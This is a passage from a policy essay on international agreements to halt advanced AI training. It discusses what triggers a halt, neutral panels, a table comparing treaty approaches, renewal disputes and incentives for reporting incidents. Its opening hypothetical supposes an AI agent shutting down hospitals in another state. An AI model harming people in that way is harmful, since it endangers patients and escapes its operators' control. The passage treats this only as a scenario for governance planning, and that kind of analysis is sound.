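If the trigger is cross-border damage, some duties can begin before anyone assigns blame. If an AI agent shuts down hospitals in state A, both states could immediately order their companies to preserve and search their records. A WHO emergency declaration similarly describes an event without accusing anyone. Other countries still punished the countries that had Ebola, so A would have to promise not to impose sanctions during the search.

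None of this would force B to stop its companies if it rejected the panel's finding. A would still have only the responses it had before, such as restarting its own training or cutting trade. But a neutral finding would help A persuade other countries to join it. The American claim of 2020 failed because America's closest allies thought it was wrong. In 2025 nine Council members voted against keeping Iran's sanctions lifted, and more countries joined the Europeans in enforcing them than had joined the United States.

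### Which disputes do the other approaches escape?

A shelf-ready draft and a series of small agreements avoid some of these arguments altogether, but they put others off.

| Dispute | Shelf-ready draft | Step-by-step approach |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model reached the agreed level? | Escapes it, if the halt starts as soon as the treaty takes effect | Escapes it, because no halt depends on the answer |
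| Whose agent did the damage? | Postpones it until the crisis, when it affects whether B will sign | Postpones it until the first serious alert |
| Is a party breaking the rules? | Postpones it until the treaty is in force | Faces it early, over smaller matters |
| Is it safe to end the halt? | Postpones it until the halt is under way | Postpones it until governments negotiate a halt |

With a stored draft, signing replaces the trigger. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated doesn't sign, and nobody has to prove it wrong. This is simpler than a panel, but it gives every government the veto that reverse consensus takes away.

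The parties would disagree about measurements again when one of them wanted to end the halt. MIRI's draft doesn't settle what would justify lifting its restrictions, so disagreement between the United States and China would keep the halt in place. That is safer if the danger is real, but it also lets the country that was behind hold the leader back for years by never agreeing to end the halt. The clause for A and B has the same problem, because a halt renews every six months unless both institutes accept that training is safe. The treaty could require the independent panel to confirm each renewal after, say, two years.

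The draft's last resort, force against a project heading for superintelligence, also needs a trigger. Someone has to judge that a particular project is heading there, perhaps from intelligence they won't share. Governments adopting the draft would be wise to agree in advance on who makes that judgement, even if they settle nothing else about disputes.

The step-by-step approach avoids most disputes because little depends on the outcome. If officials in B send an alert about an incident that turns out to be minor, A's officials lose only an afternoon. The experts quoted earlier disagree about which incidents should count, but two governments could open the channel with a vague definition and refine that definition later.

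That could change once a government thinks a report might later count as evidence for a halt. B would then have the same reason to keep quiet that countries with Ebola had in 2014, and the channel would carry fewer warnings just as it became more important. A conditional agreement could reduce this problem by setting a milder response for incidents that a country reports itself. If B reports an incident within a day, the first response would be an investigation and more frequent tests, but if A finds out some other way, the temporary halt would begin at once.
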